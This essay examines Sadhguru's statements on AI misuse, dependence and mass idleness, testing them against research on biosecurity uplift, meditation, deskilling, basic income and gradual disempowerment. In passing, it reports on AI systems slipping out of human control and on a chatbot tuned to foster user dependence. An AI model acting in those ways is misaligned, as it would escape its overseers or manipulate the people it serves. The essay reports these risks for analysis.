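# Sadhguru on the dangers of AI: misuse, dependence and unconscious humans

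## Who Sadhguru is and what he means by intellect and consciousness

The Indian yogi Jaggi Vasudev teaches, writes and speaks under the name Sadhguru. In 1992 he founded the Isha Foundation, which runs an ashram and yoga centre at Coimbatore in southern India. His flagship course, Inner Engineering, is a programme of yoga and meditation promoted as a way to raise the student's consciousness. *Sadhguru*, the Isha Foundation's profile of its founder, puts the audience for his programmes at "millions". *SRS #315 Sadhguru*, a guest biography for an American podcast, the Shawn Ryan Show, lists 6.1 billion video views in 2025, videos in 35 languages and more than 19 million volunteers. These are promotional figures. According to the same biography, his soil campaign reached over 4.1 billion people, about half the world's population, which must include some people who had only very brief contact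 with it.

Sadhguru has been talking about artificial intelligence since at least 2018, often in answer to questions from students, journalists and business audiences. He welcomes it, expects machines to overtake human thinking, and thinks the danger lies in people who cannot stop themselves. His position has to be pieced together from talks, interviews and columns, many of them undated or republished years later. The dates matter because the AI of 2018 was very different from the AI of 2025.

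Sadhguru published a version of his column on whether future technology will be a boon or a bane in *Forest Flower* in July 2018. The Nepali magazine B360 has since reprinted it as *Will Technology of the Future Become Boon or Bane?*, without indicating its age. In *Can Robots Become Human?*, a video from November 2020, Sadhguru (2020) answers a student. *Future of AI & Consciousness* (Sadhguru, 2025), a podcast episode from September, features an interview he gave in Dubai in February. *What Does Artificial Intelligence’s Growth Mean for Humanity?*, an undated reply to a question, states his general attitude most directly. His example of machine conversation there is a program that kept up friendships by email with twenty lines of vocabulary, and he treats machine thinking as still to come, so the reply probably predates the chatbots that appeared from late 2022.

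### Intellect and the other parts of the mind

In *The Four Parts of the Mind*, an audience member asks Sadhguru what a creative mind is, and he replies that "mind" is too blunt a word to be useful. The talk is undated, but he mentions iPhones, so it is from 2007 or later. He says yogic tradition counts sixteen parts of the mind and subdivides them into as many as 84,000. For teaching, he groups them into four.

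*Buddhi* is the intellect. He compares it to a scalpel because it learns about things by cutting them up. He thinks this works for physical objects but fails for life. If you dissect your mother, you may learn all about her liver and kidneys, but you will no longer have a mother. *Ahankara* is identity, the hand that holds the scalpel. The intellect defends whatever a person identifies with, such as a family or a nation. *Manas* is memory, which he locates throughout the body rather than just in the brain. When a distant grandmother's nose appears on a descendant's face, he sees this as the body remembering. *Chitta*, the last of the four, is an intelligence that holds no memory. In an undated account of consciousness, Sadhguru says this matters so much to him because memory separates one person from another and a friend from a stranger, so an intelligence without memory would have no boundary.

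Sadhguru's forecast about machines follows from the first of these parts. He says thought can only rearrange data that a person has already gathered and cannot come up with anything absolutely new. Because a computer also takes in data, analyses it and acts on the result, he expects it to eventually do the intellect's whole job better than the intellect does. In his reply on AI's growth, he says computers will soon think "a million times better" than people.

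The forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. But Sadhguru's premise that thought never produces anything new is doubtful. A proof that nobody has written before still uses familiar symbols and rules of inference. If that makes it recycling, his claim is true only because of how he defines "new". Otherwise, intellect can create something new, whether it belongs to a person or a machine.

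He also overrates the reliability of machines. In a talk on the Isha Foundation's Inner Engineering blog, he says that people make mistakes and forge information, whereas a machine is "clear cut" and simply does the work. The foundation's introduction mentions executives and researchers trying to slow AI down, which suggests it was written in 2023 or later, though the talk may be older. His description fits a pocket calculator, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that current AI systems sometimes fabricate information, write flawed code and give misleading advice. It also describes their abilities as "jagged", meaning that they are strong on some hard tasks and weak on some simple ones.

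Sadhguru thinks the body has an intelligence beyond the intellect, and his favourite illustration is how food becomes part of the body. In the 2018 column, a man, a woman and a dog each eat the same piece of bread, and the bread becomes a man, a woman and a dog. In the blog talk, a student eats instant noodles, which become part of the student within three or four hours, and Sadhguru likens the body to a 3D printer. He says that some intelligence in the gut is building the most sophisticated machine on the planet, and that a person who gained conscious access to that intelligence would have nothing to fear from AI.

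Sadhguru uses the example of food becoming a body to make two different points. In the bread version, he says the memory a system carries determines whether bread turns into a man or a dog. In the noodle version, he treats the same process as evidence of an intelligence beyond intellect. His long account of consciousness offers a way to reconcile the two. There he compares a living being to a soap bubble, in which memory is the thin film of soap that gives the shape and consciousness is the air inside. Memory would then explain why the bread becomes one body rather than another, and the memoryless intelligence would explain why it becomes alive at all. A biologist would say that digestion breaks the bread into small molecules and that cells build them into tissue under the direction of genes, which are stored information. Described that way, the example does not show an intelligence that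 works without data.

Sadhguru's four parts of the mind are yogic categories for sorting what a practitioner is meant to notice and train, not a rival theory in physiology. He gives no unit for *chitta* and no test of how much of it someone has reached. Not all students of yoga sort the mind as he does. *The mind*, a 2015 essay by the writer of the book *Tantra Illuminated*, treats *chitta* in the premodern sources as a general word for the mind, covering attention, identity and judgement together. The essay reports that its writer had not found the fourfold list in any premodern text, and attributes the list to twentieth-century Western influence. This is one writer's account, but it differs greatly from Sadhguru's, because it places the impressions left by past experience in the *buddhi*, which is itself part of *chitta*. The idea of a *chitta* free of memory therefore comes from Sadhguru's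 usage, or his school's, and does not follow from the Sanskrit word itself.

### Several meanings of "consciousness"

Sadhguru uses "consciousness" in its simplest sense to mean deliberate action. In an undated text on hatha yoga, the branch of yoga that works through the body, he contrasts it with compulsiveness, his word for acting without being able to stop or choose. His example is the ashram's two daily meals, at ten in the morning and seven in the evening. People arrive hungry, but they wait with the food in front of them until everyone has a plate and all have said an invocation together. They are still hungry, but they don't act on it compulsively. He says the capacity to move from compulsiveness to consciousness distinguishes human beings from animals, and he calls someone who has not completed the move only a "human becoming".

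At other times he uses "consciousness" to mean a wide sense of self. He wrote in 2018 that technology is a double-edged sword, and that which way it swings depends on whether the person holding it has an inclusive or an exclusive identity. Someone with an inclusive identity experiences other people as part of himself or herself. Sadhguru tends to conflate this with deliberate action, but a disciplined officer may choose every move deliberately and still care only about one nation's dead.

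Sadhguru also uses "consciousness" to mean *chitta*, or *turya*, the memoryless intelligence. In another undated piece, he calls consciousness in this sense "the very basis of creation" rather than an act, an idea or a quality. In his longer account, he repeats much of that piece word for word and adds that consciousness is not wakefulness, alertness or understanding, and that dogs, pigs and even rocks have some degree of it. He says people cannot raise or lower it, only improve their access to it.

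Most philosophers and scientists who write about consciousness, by contrast, mean subjective experience, which a creature or system has if there is something it is like to be it. A person in pain has subjective experience, but on the usual view a person under a deep general anaesthetic does not, which is why consciousness researchers are interested in anaesthesia. Sadhguru considers anaesthesia irrelevant to consciousness because it only shuts down certain functions of the body. He comes close to the usual meaning when he says that people experience being alive only because they are conscious. Listeners may not notice when he moves from one meaning to another.

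In his best-known line about machines, Sadhguru says that a robot can do everything a person can do, except that "it cannot meditate because there is no consciousness". He thinks machines can artificially produce both thought and emotion, so meditation is the only difference he draws between people and machines. He then jokes that in the end only meditators will have jobs.

Whether a robot lacks consciousness, as Sadhguru claims, depends on what he means by consciousness. If he means memoryless intelligence, the claim is true almost by definition, because he describes a computer as stored data and operations on that data, so no part of it could be free of memory. But if a rock is conscious to some degree, a robot should be too, and it must lack access to consciousness, not consciousness itself. His longer account leans toward this second reading. He calls the idea of making a machine conscious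 "ridiculous", but adds that nobody can generate consciousness in a human being either, and that a person can only drop the identities that stand in the way.

Sadhguru's idea of deliberate action gives an odder result when applied to a robot. In the text on hatha yoga, he says that a person who sits still with no compulsiveness left is already in meditation, without needing instructions. His examples of compulsion are hunger, sexuality and a full bladder. A robot has none of these, so it would seem to meet his standard. One could reply that a robot is entirely compulsive because it can only run its program. Sadhguru does not make that argument in these texts, and anyone making it would have to explain why a brain obeying physical law is any freer.

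Taken in its ordinary sense, the line means that robots have no subjective experience. That may well be true, but it is disputed, and nothing Sadhguru says about *chitta* or compulsions settles it, because he was not talking about subjective experience. People who think he has explained why machines cannot feel have misunderstood him. What a machine without feelings might still do is a separate question.

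### His welcome for AI

Sadhguru warns about AI, but he is, on the whole, pleased about it. When asked whether AI was a sensible priority for humanity, he replied, "Any intelligence is good." He said it would be fantastic if the walls of your house turned out to be intelligent, and that only a person who needs to be the smartest one in the room would mind. He also argued that more intelligence should lead to more truth, because people spread falsehoods out of ignorance as well as deceit.

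His enthusiasm has lasted. In 2018 he looked forward to the day machines take over as a "holiday". *Sadhguru*, a Gulf News column by Makarand Paranjape published in January, most likely of 2021, describes him laughing that AI might put professors out of business. He also insisted that "memory is not intelligence" and that more memory would not help people attend to their own bodies and minds. *With AI, Power Of 'Intellectual Coolies' Is Going To Go Away* (2025), in the Free Press Journal, reports that in November 2025 he told more than 200 business leaders at his yoga centre that AI would end the power of "intellectual coolies" and that he was happy about it. "Coolie" is a colonial-era word for a hired labourer, now widely taken as an insult. He applied it to people who live by processing information, and he separately worries about what they will do with their free time.

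"Any intelligence is good" is stronger than his considered view, however. He also compares the intellect, whose work he expects machines to take over, to a sharp knife that cuts its owner if the hand is unsteady. In 2018 he gave much the same warning about technology, calling it a double-edged sword. Most of what he has said fits the view that a sharper intellect, human or artificial, is good for people who are fit to use it. His Inner Engineering course is meant to make people fit to use it, and the website version of the 2018 column ends with an advertisement for the course. His interest in promoting the course is a reason to check his diagnosis against evidence gathered by people with no course to offer, though it does not make him wrong.

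### How researchers divide the risks

Researchers start from how AI can lead to harm, rather than from the state of the person using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) into "malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks".

Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. The report's examples are scams, fraud and blackmail, manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself. They include everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and bad code, and also loss of control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence published before December 2025, its writers judged that systems of the time lacked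 the capabilities for that but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The two the report covers are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of human autonomy, including people's ability to think critically and make informed choices. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

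According to the report, the evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for risks that depend on future capabilities it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report's categories also overlap. For example, a companion chatbot that its developer has tuned to keep users talking can foster psychological dependence, which the report covers under both manipulation and autonomy.

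Sadhguru's remarks about compulsive people correspond most closely to the risk of malicious use, and his fear that people will come to depend on their devices corresponds to the risk to autonomy. Malfunctions are harder to fit into his scheme, because an AI system can do harm by giving false advice to a careful, well-meaning person even when nobody has acted compulsively.

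## Misuse: why he blames compulsive people and not the technology

### The argument and its analogies

Sadhguru makes his fullest case about misuse in the Isha Foundation's *Will Technology Destroy Humanity?*, the transcript of his reply to someone worried that virtual reality breeds escapism and gaming addiction. It has no date, but he gives the world's population as 7.6 billion, which suggests 2017 or 2018. He soon widens the answer to "artificial intelligence or anything". His argument runs roughly like this:

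1. Technology only enlarges what human beings can do.
2. A larger capability is not a problem in itself, and it always solves something.
3. Compulsive people, who cannot stop what they have started, turn any capability to harm.
4. Conscious people would use every capability for their own wellbeing and everybody else's.
5. So the cure is conscious people and conscious leaders.

He defends the first two steps with the examples of a laptop and a microphone. He says someone could split a colleague's head open with a laptop, but even if this happened in ten offices, nobody should conclude that laptops are dangerous. The laptop example is persuasive because a laptop is a poor weapon, and an attacker without one would pick up a chair instead.

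The microphone is a fairer comparison for AI, because it lets Sadhguru reach people who could not otherwise hear him. He says that if he started screaming into it, the microphone would not be the problem. He is right that he would be to blame, but without the microphone only the nearest listeners would suffer, and a sound engineer who could not calm him down would turn down the volume. Sadhguru moves directly from who is at fault to what would reduce the damage, though the two questions can have different answers.

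The step from the third point to the fourth depends on Sadhguru's habit of treating deliberate action and concern for others as the same thing. A patient fraudster acts deliberately without caring about the people he cheats, and more self-control would not change that.

His two large-scale examples are war and trade. He says most cutting-edge technology has always gone into military use, and takes this as proof that people do not know how to use it for their own good. He gives no figures for "most", and weapons programmes take years of planning and budgeting, which makes them hard to call compulsive. An arms race fits his idea better, since each government keeps building because the other does and neither can stop. But if only one government became conscious, it would still face the threat of an armed neighbour.

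He starts his account of trade with people swapping spare rice for chicken and spare potatoes for eggs. Now, he says, governments urge everyone to borrow, and people tell him he has no creditworthiness because he has never taken a loan. His main example is a container ship of about 40,000 tons that had just broken through thinning Arctic ice to open a route 8,000 kilometres shorter. He calls this "compulsive commerce". Yet the managers who sent the ship may have decided calmly. A shorter route saves money, and a company that refused to use it could lose business to one that did. If there is a compulsion, it comes from competition, and ending it would take an agreement or law that binds all the companies. Sadhguru could say that conscious leaders would make such an agreement, but that is a more political remedy than the one he usually offers.

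### Dreamforce and the problem of speed

In September 2024 he made the argument at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, on a panel with the primatologist Jane Goodall and the actor Matthew McConaughey. In *From Treetops to AI*, an edited excerpt from the Isha Foundation, he calls AI "a tremendous empowerment" that could make people superhuman, but says this is good only if their intentions and identities are inclusive. He expected upheavals wherever nations, organisations or political parties distrust one another. He also said AI would move so fast that people would have too little time to catch up, causing "pretty serious collateral damage".

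His diagnosis does not easily account for how fast AI spreads. A clerk may lose a job before having time to train for another, even if the clerk and every user of the software behave consciously. The pace depends on the combined decisions of developers about when to release a system, employers about when to adopt it, and governments about how much notice to demand, rather than on a trait of any one user. Sadhguru might answer that these decision-makers are themselves compulsive. Some may be, but then his remedy has to work on a fairly small number of executives and officials, and teaching yoga to millions is an indirect way to reach them.

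Goodall told the panel that she could think of many good uses for AI and was already using it to identify chimpanzees in camera-trap photographs, but she feared what would happen if it got into the wrong hands. She compared it to a saw, which can cut up dead wood or fell a living tree, and asked, "Can AI answer how we keep it out of bad hands?" Sadhguru, who spoke next, talked about how people could become more inclusive but did not say how to keep AI away from people who did not. McConaughey thought there was no way to keep it from tyrants and hoped that more of it would end up in good hands.

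*AI, Humanity*, a fuller transcript of the session, also includes a comparison that the foundation's excerpt leaves out. Sadhguru said that an ant can crawl wherever it likes, but an elephant cannot because it would crush too many things, and that human beings have become "way bigger than elephants". An elephant no more careless than an ant still does more damage because it is bigger, so by his own account capability matters as well as character.

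### Willing and able

Researchers who worry about misuse start from the same point. They hold that the danger depends on how many people want to do harm and how many of them are able to.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system has 1 billion users and one in a million, or 1,000 people, is willing to do grave harm. If 1% of them are able to do it, 10 people are both willing and able. Now suppose a spiritual movement halves the number who are willing to 500, while better AI raises the share who are able to 10%. Then 50 people are both willing and able, five times as many. To keep the number at 10, the movement would have had to persuade 90% of the original 1,000 to give up their willingness to do harm.

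Sadhguru's claim is true in the extreme case, because if nobody were willing to misuse AI, the ability to do so would not matter. Otherwise, it matters both how many people are willing and how many are able. The illustration is also crude because it assumes that willing people are as able as everyone else, and it leaves out the defenders, who get better tools too.

Experiments can test whether AI makes more people able to do grave harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,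 with the safety filters off. Neither group received training in the techniques, and both had to work out which materials to use.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group tended to get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also succeeded more often at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the gap. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

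So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is still somewhat reassuring, because if the 1.4 applied to the invented numbers above, 10 dangerous people would become 14 rather than 100. The comparison is loose, since laboratory exercises are not an attack and the participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

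The reassuring trial result also dates from mid-2025. In July 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. This is the lower of the company's two thresholds, and the higher one concerns new kinds of weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that even a well-resourced team would need. These are a developer's judgements about its own models and do not measure how many more novices could now succeed, but they make it unsafe to assume that the 2025 trial describes current AI.

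### The fake Sadhgurus

Faking a famous person takes much less skill than making a virus, and Sadhguru has been a target himself. He and the Isha Foundation went to court over it in 2025. The first order in the Delhi High Court's *Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev & Anr. versus Igor Isakov & Ors* (2025), dated 30 May, records their complaint that two websites carried false news of his detention by the authorities and led visitors to a supposed investment platform called Trendtastic Prism. A fake television interview showed him saying he earned a lot of money from the platform. An account on X used an animated Sadhguru to promote a digital collectible. Instagram videos used his face and voice to sell a hair product, and a bookseller used his name and image to sell books on pregnancy. Another 37 defendants ran YouTube channels with AI-generated talks in his voice.

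The court barred the people behind the fakes, including any not yet identified, from using his name, image or voice without written permission. It also gave orders to the companies in between:

- The domain-name provider had to disable the two news sites.
- X had to remove the post, and Instagram the seller's account.
- YouTube had to take down the channels and disclose what it knew about their owners.
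- Two government departments had to tell internet providers and platforms to block the material.

The plaintiffs could also report new fakes to YouTube for removal within 36 hours. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, confirms the main facts in a case summary for a 2025 judges' forum. But the court issued this interim order without hearing from the alleged fakers, so the details above are the plaintiffs' allegations.

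India TV's *Delhi HC orders Google to use its technology against ads* (2025), which seems to rely heavily on the foundation's account, describes a surge of fake YouTube advertisements about his "arrest" after the May order. On 14 October the Delhi High Court told Google, which owns YouTube, to meet the plaintiffs. Google then had to "make an endeavor" to find and remove identical or similar material with its own technology, or explain in an affidavit why it could not. IANS's *Delhi HC asks Google to remove content misusing Sadhguru's image* describes this more firmly than the judge did, as an order to identify and remove the fakes. At the same hearing, X's lawyer argued that the post about the collectible was satire. X had already taken it down, and the plaintiffs stopped asking for the user's details.

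If the complaint is accurate, the people behind the investment scheme planned it rather than acting on impulse, sending visitors through a chain of sub-domains and deliberately keeping the main address inactive. Sadhguru might say that greed is a compulsion too, but if the word covers every kind of wrongdoing, it doesn't help much to explain any of it. He asked the court to take away the scammers' accounts and websites, which would make them less able to cheat people whatever their state of mind. He can do that and teach meditation as well, but the lawsuit makes sense only if limiting what bad actors can do is worthwhile.

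### Does meditation change how people treat others?

His lasting cure is still a change in people, and researchers have tested a modest version of it in trials of meditation. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults and pooled the 16 that gave enough data. Meditation had a moderate positive effect, a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no effect. The gains were in compassion (0.37) and empathy (0.44). The reviewers found no reliable effect on prejudice, on feeling connected to others or on aggression, the outcome closest to misuse.

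Even the gain in compassion is uncertain. Most of the compassion studies mainly measured self-compassion, which is kindness to oneself. The gain was statistically significant only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, and only in comparison with people on a waiting list. The comparison with people who had been given something else to do produced almost the same estimated effect (the two estimates were 0.36 and 0.37), but with more uncertainty. The reviewers rated 61% of the trials as weak and none as strong.

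Other researchers are more hopeful. *Spreading positive change*, a review favourable to meditation, cites work by Böckler and colleagues in which up to nine months of compassion-based training increased altruistic behaviour. It also cites studies that found effects after a single session of a few minutes. *Creating mindful heroes*, a study of ninth-grade students, reports that a meta-analysis by Luberto and colleagues found a small-to-medium effect on behaviour that benefits others.

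*Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes* reports a later experiment with the opposite result. The training made people less generous toward others and the environment in the main decision tasks, although the researchers had expected it to make them more generous. A separate donation test showed no effect, perhaps because it involved only four choices.

The type of meditation may explain some of the disagreement. People doing compassion meditation deliberately practise goodwill toward others, while mindfulness mainly trains attention. Kreplin and colleagues mention a critic's example of a sniper who is fully mindful of body, thoughts and intentions before pulling the trigger. If the type of meditation does matter, Sadhguru's cure depends on whether his methods teach people to care about others, not just to act deliberately.

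The Isha studies do not settle that question. Kreplin and colleagues excluded yoga and breathing exercises, so their review does not cover his methods. *Effects of Isha Yoga Practices on Health Outcomes* (Giridharan, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine controlled studies, three of them randomised. The results were encouraging for stress, mood and wellbeing, although participants had often chosen the practice themselves and none of the studies reported blinding. None of the nine measured how participants treated other people, but the reviewers searched only for health outcomes and may have missed a study of conduct.

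Studies of his Inner Engineering course have the same limitation. *The Effect of Inner Engineering Online (IEO) Program on Reducing Stress* is a randomised trial with 71 employees of an American technology company. The comparison group had its own activity, but the outcome was stress rather than conduct. Two other studies went through ethics review at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an American hospital. *From strain to strength* followed participants for a year without a randomised comparison. The researchers used the foundation's emails, among other methods, to recruit people who had already signed up and paid for the course. *Short Term Effects of Inner Engineering Completion Online Program on Stress* reports better relationships after six weeks and declares no commercial or financial conflict of interest. The relationship result comes closest to measuring conduct, but the study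 counts relationships as part of the participant's own wellbeing, and a person can be happier with a relationship without treating anyone better.

Sadhguru would probably reply, with some grounds, that a few weeks of meditation is not the transformation he means. *Practice and proficiency of Isha Yoga for better mental health outcomes* describes Inner Engineering, with its 21-minute daily practice, as only the foundation for advanced programmes such as Shoonya and Samyama. Giridharan and colleagues also report larger mental-health benefits among experienced practitioners, though this may be partly because people whom the practice does not suit drop out.

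He has sometimes asked for far less. In the talk on technology, he says the planet could be saved if everyone sat quietly for 21 minutes a day, even without knowing how to meditate. But his reason is that people do less damage while they sit still, and he credits human laziness with having saved the planet so far. Twenty-one minutes is about 2% of a 16-hour waking day.

To make the reply testable, Sadhguru would have to say in advance who counts as transformed, using a standard other than good behaviour, such as having completed Samyama and practised daily for five years. Otherwise, he could dismiss any counterexample by saying that a long-time meditator who cheated others had never become conscious. With such a standard, researchers with no ties to the foundation could randomly select applicants for an oversubscribed programme and follow both those admitted and those turned away for several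 years. They would need evidence from colleagues, relatives or decisions involving real money, because people who have worked hard to become better may be poor judges of whether they have. A clear success would be an important finding about people who apply for yoga retreats, but people who want to do grave harm with AI are unlikely to apply.

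## Dependence, idleness and mental distress

Sadhguru also worries about the majority of AI users, who do not want to hurt anyone. He fears that they cannot put their devices down, that they will lose their purpose once machines do the work, and that loneliness is making them mentally ill. Of these fears, only the one about work is mainly about AI. He was talking about phone addiction years before the current chatbots, and he usually traces loneliness to modern life and to how people handle their own minds.

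### Phones and other compulsions

In the Isha Foundation's *How to Deal with Mobile Addiction?*, from May 2017, someone asks how to meditate with phones and WhatsApp around. Sadhguru replies that you can switch the phone off and the world will manage without you. In an undated conversation with the Bollywood actor Ranveer Singh, which the Isha Foundation published, he recalls driving around India to build the foundation. He would stop at a roadside telephone booth, give the owner 5,000 rupees in advance and make calls for four to six hours while other customers gestured at him to come out. Having relied on those booths, he has little patience with people who complain about mobile phones.

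He thinks these people are really complaining about their own compulsiveness. In the talk defending laptops and microphones, published by the Isha Foundation, he points to "technology de-addiction centers" that now exist alongside those for drugs and alcohol. He says that people do not know when to stop eating, drinking or shopping, and that the phone is no different.

Sadhguru told Singh that the gadget "has become a drug", but joked that it keeps a lot of people from drinking. The joke weakens his case, because a compulsive drinker who becomes a compulsive phone user is still compulsive but does less damage to their liver. So the harm depends partly on what people use compulsively, and companies design phones and AI.

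An experiment with logic puzzles shows that an AI assistant's design can affect how much people rely on it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants could ask a simulated AI assistant for help, and they asked more often when the price of asking was lower. The lower price changed their behaviour without making them any less conscious. Those who asked for help also did worse once the researchers took the assistant away, especially if they had done less thinking of their own. This correlation doesn't show that asking for help made them worse, because people who are bad at puzzles may ask for more help.

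The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a 2025 observational study of experienced doctors at several centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI afterwards.

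Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study covered only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same class of AI did not improve detection. The study therefore justifies more research but does not prove that AI makes doctors worse. If these doctors did lose skill, they lost it by using the equipment their hospitals gave them, which is not what compulsiveness usually means.

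Other results depend on the kind of help the AI gives. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which a specially designed AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. It also cites a paper by Liu and colleagues which found that AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working alone. The evidence closest to Sadhguru's view comes from *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment in which feedback encouraging users to pay attention to their own thinking made them less likely to hand that thinking over to the AI. This is a modest form of what he calls using technology consciously, though the reminders came from software. Preventing a loss of skill is also easier than producing a gain, and the paper describes a further challenge, which is for users to do better afterwards than people who never had AI.

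### A holiday that drives people crazy

Sadhguru thinks most people will soon have far more free time. On the Inner Engineering blog, Sadhguru says that professions as we know them will be "meaningless" in 10 to 15 years. He gave his most specific forecast of what would follow to Mastakar (2025), in *Sadhguru Shares How Technology Can Be A Tool For Deep Awareness*, an interview that the Free Press Journal ran in July of that year. He said people were talking about a "universal survival kit" within 15 to 20 years, meaning enough money for everyone to live on without working. Given the way human beings are now, he expected roughly this:

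- 40% could slip into indolence, overeating, alcohol and drugs.
- 20–30% could become arrogant and constantly fight with others.
- 20–30% could become "super productive and wonderful".

He cites no source for these figures. The two ranges add up to 100% only at their upper ends, and to 80% at their lower ends. They are best read as a guess that most people would cope badly and a minority very well. The guess leaves out people in between, such as those who would raise children, see friends and watch a fair amount of television, and there may be a great many of them.

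In an earlier conversation with Makarand Paranjape for Gulf News, probably in 2021, Sadhguru said that in 20 to 40 years large sections of humanity might not need to work, because a few people would manage the systems that looked after the rest. He thought this much leisure would "drive people crazy", though it ought to be ideal, and that they might need medication to keep them out of mischief. He said later generations would regress mentally, morally and physically unless everyone learned to be more conscious. He thought this decline had already begun in rich countries, where he said people relied on pills and alcohol and used their phones during dinner.

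Yet he is delighted that the work is going away. According to the Free Press Journal, he also said in his November 2025 speech about "intellectual coolies" that "only data-related things will go away". He promised entrepreneurs a million new possibilities, but said AI would be a challenge for people who had expected one good job interview to settle their lives. In the 2018 column reprinted by B360, he says it will be "a great day" when people no longer have to work for a living.

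These remarks are consistent if free time is good only for people who are prepared for it. He is hopeful about what machines will make possible but doubts that people are ready for it. In the column, he says the sooner societies invest in consciousness, the less "aberration" there will be when machines take over, and he asks why cities have hospitals, schools and toilets but nowhere to meditate. In the 2025 interview, he says he wants to raise the share of people who do wonderful things.

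In the 2018 column, Sadhguru says it is "inevitable" that people will explore deeper dimensions of themselves once machines do their thinking, and that they will "definitely" invest in consciousness once survival is no longer an issue. But by 2025, he says that free time alone turns only 20–30% of people into anything admirable. He may have become more pessimistic, or he may have been trying to encourage readers in 2018. The later claim is more useful because evidence could disprove it.

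### What happens when people get free money

Trials of guaranteed income test part of the forecast. The largest in the United States, the OpenResearch study, is connected with AI through Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that a universal basic income could become necessary as technology eliminates traditional jobs, according to CBS News. For three years from 2020, the researchers gave 1,000 low-income people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month, according to The Hill. Recipients' income averaged less than $29,000, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40%.

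The economist Eva Vivalt, who led the research on employment, told the University of Toronto that recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week on average and earned $1,500 a year less than they otherwise would have. The drop in hours is about 3% of a 40-hour week. According to Workplace Insight's *If you offer people universal basic income, they work less*, employment rose in both groups during the study, but recipients ended up 2 percentage points less likely to have a job.

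The reduction in work varied between groups. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* puts it at 2.8 hours a week for single parents, with no statistically significant effect on other recipients. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* breaks the results down by age. People in their twenties worked a little under two hours less, but extra time in education made up for most of it, so most of that reduction was not idleness. The researchers detected no effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40.

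Vivalt estimated that recipients spent perhaps 1% of the money, about $10 a month, on things like gambling, smoking and alcohol, and she saw no sign that the payments enabled addiction. Recipients reported using less alcohol and fewer drugs, though some may have underreported their use to look deserving.

This is good evidence that unconditional money does not corrupt people by itself, but much weaker evidence about a world without jobs. The participants knew the payments would stop after three years, and $1,000 a month does not replace most wages. The University of Chicago Urban Labs (2024) also caution that the early papers do not cover long-term outcomes. Above all, most recipients who had jobs kept them. They gained about an hour of free time a week, while Sadhguru is talking about people who gain 40 hours.

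Losing a job also means losing a routine, colleagues and a role in society, and if AI took most jobs, everyone in a town might lose these at about the same time. A closer test would follow people who lost their jobs when their town's main employer shut down, and who then received payments that fully replaced their wages for at least ten years. Sadhguru would have a strong case if 40% of them turned to drink and drugs while a similar town that kept its jobs saw no such change.

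### Losing balance or losing power

Some AI researchers also fear a world in which nobody needs human workers, but for a different reason. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because neither can run without them. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money mainly because someone wants your work. Governments have had to attend to their citizens because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

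If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in most roles, this reason to look after them disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't. The winners can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop the process. This can happen without any AI system plotting against people. People might be richer than today, thanks to investments or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

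Sadhguru assumes that people will receive the survival kit and keep receiving it. He says that a few people will manage the systems while everyone else has leisure, then moves straight on to the effects of that leisure. Kulveit and colleagues would ask who those few people are and what would stop them from cutting off the rest. If a state that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies halved the basic income, the recipients could not go on strike, because nobody would need their work, and they would pay too little tax for a tax revolt to matter. Years of meditation might help them bear the cut more calmly but would not give them any more power to reverse it.

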